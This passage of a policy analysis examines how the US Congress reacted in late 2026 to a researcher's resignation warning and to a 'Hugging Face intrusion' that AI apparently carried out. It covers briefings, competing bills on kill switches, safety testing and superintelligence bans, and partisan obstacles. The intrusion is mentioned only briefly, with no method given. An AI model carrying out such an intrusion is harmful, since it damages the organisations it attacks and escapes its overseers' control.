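The timing suggests that Coxon's post mattered, because the rush of statements began only after it, two months after the Hugging Face intrusion. The timing is not conclusive, since Congress spends most of August away from Washington and investigators published their findings on the intrusion only late that month. In the same week as Coxon's warning, senators from both parties were demanding answers from OpenAI about the intrusion (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). The most likely explanation is that Coxon's post made members speak when they did, while the intrusion gave them a reason they could defend to colleagues who thought extinction far-fetched.

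*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that, according to people close to a set of Senate negotiations, Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the talks. The negotiators were Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. But aides told Roll Call that the bill they were negotiating built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had already taken through committee in the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Coxon may therefore have revived an existing effort.

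Press coverage is difficult to separate from the events themselves. Political reporters followed the story closely and asked members for their views. Members find it hard not to answer a question about human extinction, so some of the attention in those weeks came from journalists seeking reactions. Coxon's post had also spread widely on X, where many members or their aides could have seen it directly.

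AI companies were lobbying too. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, OpenAI emailed congressional offices, urging Congress to pass AI safety legislation. By the following weekend, the heads of several AI companies were calling for regulation. Industries rarely ask for regulation, and these requests may have made the subject feel safer for members who normally avoid offending business.

The evidence for pressure from voters is weaker. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said that AI was consistently one of the top issues voters raised with him, and perhaps the top one. But Foster is a physicist who was already pressing for a committee on AI, so voters who care about the subject may be more likely to mention it to him. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue of the campaign. This is compatible with the polls, which measure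 concern about AI but not whether that concern affects votes.

Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, said that Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing, and that AI should be a priority for the next Congress. Many of his colleagues also talked about acting in 2027 if Democrats won a majority in the election. A party that expects to gain power has reason to raise a problem before an election but wait until afterwards to legislate, when it can write the law with fewer concessions.

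### An hour with three experts

Curi (2026) reported in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* that on 9 September Sanders invited all senators to a private briefing the following week. In his letter he cited Coxon's post. The session was due to last an hour, and the speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and had sat on the April panel. Cotra was one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion.

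Stan notes that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the programme. Company executives had dominated the guest list at the first AI Insight Forum in 2023, which more than 60 senators attended, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). Sanders's choice of speakers avoided the executives' conflict of interest, but it included no prominent sceptic to put the case of senators who doubted the danger. Cotra was perhaps the most useful of the three speakers for those senators, because she had studied something AI had already done, while Hinton and Tegmark are best known for warning about what it might do.

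The briefing went ahead on 16 September. Afterwards Tegmark told Fox News Digital that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington, and he called for an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) describes the session as bipartisan. A private briefing has no official transcript or attendance record, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many senators came, what they asked or whether anyone changed position.

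Tegmark has also campaigned for years, so his impression is not neutral, and senators are as likely as British politicians to be polite to a guest. Two weeks later, Hawley called in a newspaper article for mandatory testing of advanced AI, but he had sponsored a bill on testing before the briefing.

### The bills

Members who wanted to act had many bills to choose from, several of which predated Coxon's warning. None of the bills had become law by early December.

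| Proposal | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu–Moran bill | Require a "kill switch" in powerful AI models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | No House vote before the election |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control | Sponsors asked for a vote but did not get one before the election |
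| FRONTIER Act (Trahan–Obernolte) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, accept independent reviews and report dangerous incidents; override state laws on AI development for three years | No House vote before the election |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Unveiled on 23 September; no vote before the election |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | Address catastrophic risks, with details unpublished in mid-September | Talks at a standstill by 29 September |
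| Warner bill | Create an AI Safety Board with access to new models at least 45 days before release | Cruz blocked it on 29 September |

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had promised to combine their ban on superintelligence with a pause on advanced AI. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill would create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The bill was the most drastic proposal and the easiest for Republican leaders to attack.

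The other bills proposed less, and their sponsors disagreed about which part of government should check the most powerful models. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, while Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran chose Homeland Security. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act with the California Republican Jay Obernolte. She said it would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see the work, instead of burying it among the national security agencies.

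Legislators found it harder to agree on whether federal law should override state law. Cruz wanted federal standards to deal with what he called a patchwork of state rules. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. The three-year override in the FRONTIER Act put off some Democrats and AI safety advocates, although Trahan's office says other safety organisations endorsed the bill. States had already passed laws that an override could displace, and California's governor had just signed two more, one of which provides for independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models.

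Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to bypass these disputes on 29 September. He asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which needs no vote but fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), he said that the bill would give the new board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that Congress should not legislate hastily. The bill did not yet have a number, so Warner is unlikely to have expected it to pass that day, but his request forced its opponents to object in public.

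Warner told the Senate that no member he had spoken to in either party thought Congress should do nothing. If he was right, the senators resembled the state and local officials in earlier surveys, who agreed more about the need for regulation than about its form. Even near-universal support for passing a law does not guarantee that any particular bill will have enough votes.

Cruz's negotiations had also stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." He and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would take no action before the election.

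### Why Republican leaders held back

The speaker of the House decides which bills reach the floor. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, had four working days left before a six-week recess, and some Democrats asked him to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson refused to hurry, saying that companies worried about their own technology could slow down on their own and that the United States would lose its lead over China if there were a moratorium.

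Johnson's argument about China applies to Sanders's proposal but much less to the others, because a kill switch or an independent safety review might delay some releases but would not stop AI development. His argument that companies can slow down alone also has a weakness, because a company that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and staff to them. Its leaders might therefore want a rule that binds everyone.

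Johnson planned a House vote on data centres. By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the election was a weak one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). As in the states, complaints about electricity bills led to more legislative progress than warnings about losing control of AI.

On 14 September, President Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and intelligent president. His opposition made a law much less likely because he could veto it. It also signalled to Republican members what position to take, though some avoided following it. Obernolte said he believed Trump had meant to criticise excessive regulation, which let him keep promoting his bill without contradicting the president. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, openly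 rejected the word "hoax", though he still wanted the industry to take the lead on rules.

Other Republicans doubted the people giving the warnings. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) reports what several of them told Fox News Digital. Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected that large companies wanted regulation to suppress smaller competitors. This is a reasonable worry about any rule that is expensive to follow, but a bill can reduce the problem by covering only the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does.

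*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. The chief executives' call for regulation therefore did less than it might have to bring the parties together. Unlike Coxon, who had given up his shares, the executives still had a financial stake in the details of the rules.

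Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, also treated lack of knowledge as a reason to wait. Asked about acting that year, he said AI was "too complex a subject". Congress has its own auditors and researchers who could help members understand it, so his remark supports consulting them as much as it supports delay. Members with technical training disagreed about the urgency. Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist, saw "a false sense of urgency", while Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, warned of a possible "Chernobyl moment".

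On 29 September Trump and Johnson met technology executives at the White House, including Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The president and the executives signed a joint commitment that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and says that turning the steps into law might make sense "over time". Johnson praised the industry's principles and promised no legislation. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies preparing to go public would put safety ahead of their share price.

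The commitment let Republican leaders say something was being done, but it left outsiders with little to check. In August the White House had given a handful of companies its voluntary framework for reviewing new models, and more than two dozen advocates from the left and right were asking to see it. Hawley was glad that the administration was already doing some testing informally, but he wanted a law to make sure it continued.

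### Focusing events and the laws that follow them

The Hugging Face intrusion was a focusing event, and Coxon's resignation had a similar effect although it involved no damage. After studying House votes, Kingdon examined how subjects reach the government's agenda and argued that major change is most likely when people recognise a problem, a workable proposal is ready and the politics are favourable at the same time. Such opportunities tend to be brief. An event can make people recognise a problem almost overnight, but it cannot by itself produce an agreed bill or remove a hostile president.

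In September 2026 Congress had too many proposals for addressing the problem AI researchers had warned about, and its leaders opposed most of them. Members of both parties were working together on several bills, but that was not enough to secure a House vote or the 60 votes that most legislation needs in the Senate.

Solender points out that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises. The examples are the laws on infrastructure, on semiconductors and research, and on guns that Congress passed after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol and the COVID pandemic. They suggest that legislation can take a long time to follow a crisis. The House passed the infrastructure law ten months after the attack and the semiconductor law more than eighteen months after it. Only the gun law came quickly, a month after a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde,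 Texas, and Congress had already been arguing about the options for decades.

The Hugging Face intrusion killed nobody, and most voters had probably never heard of the company. Schatz said the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election, and otherwise deal with the subject afterwards. Obernolte's remark about Chernobyl shows that he also expected a disaster to force Congress to act, which is why he wanted to act before one. This is awkward for advocates of AI safety, because the events most likely to produce a law quickly are the ones the law is supposed to prevent. A law written in the weeks after a disaster may also deal only with what went wrong that time.

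### After the election

Democrats won control of both chambers in November and will take over in January 2027. Smith links the result to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares in the following days, though share prices can fall for many reasons. Cruz had said that his committee could consider a bill in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress. But on 7 December Smith still described a federal standard as something the new Congress might bring.

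In September, the proposal with the best prospects was a select committee, a temporary panel devoted to AI. Lieu and Foster wanted one in the House, and Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan one. Solender found wide support for the idea among Democrats, although some members of existing committees feared losing jurisdiction. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries was undecided. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) recommends a committee of both chambers to address the danger of AI systems that automate AI research.

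Such a committee would give some members and staff the time to learn the subject properly. If it had subpoena power, as House Democrats were planning, it could also compel companies to hand over unpublished safety tests. But select committees often lack the authority to write legislation, so their findings have to pass through the standing committees that resent them.

A Democratic majority will not remove the other obstacles. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and overriding his veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Bills from 2026 that have not passed before the new Congress begins will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sponsors with Republican partners, such as Lieu, Blumenthal and Trahan, will start with an advantage over Sanders and Casar, who have none.
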